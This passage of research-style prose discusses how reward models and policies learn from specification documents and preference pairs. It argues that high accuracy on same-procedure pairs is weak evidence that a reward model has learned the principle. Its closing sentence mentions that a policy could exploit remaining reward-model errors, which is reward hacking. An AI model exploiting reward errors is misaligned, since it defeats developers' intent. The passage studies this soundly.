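A related experiment suggests why reasons matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about a specification and then on examples of good behaviour. Because the examples fit more than one rule, two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

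Pairs built from axioms leave the same ambiguity. If one answer in each pair contains corrupted facts, the network may learn to recognise the style of the corruption instead of the false claims. Results from the 2023 preference model by Rosset and colleagues are consistent with this. The model nearly always chose the intended answer in new pairs built for thoroughness, but on WebGPT it barely beat the rule of picking the longer answer. High accuracy on pairs from the same procedure is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned the principle. Developers would learn more by testing it on pairs built from the same principle by a different procedure.

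They could also attach the reason to each pair, for example "the second answer gives the wrong year". Kutasov and colleagues' results make this worth trying, but most of their experiments trained a policy to imitate text. A reward model might respond differently, and a policy trained on its scores could still exploit any remaining errors.
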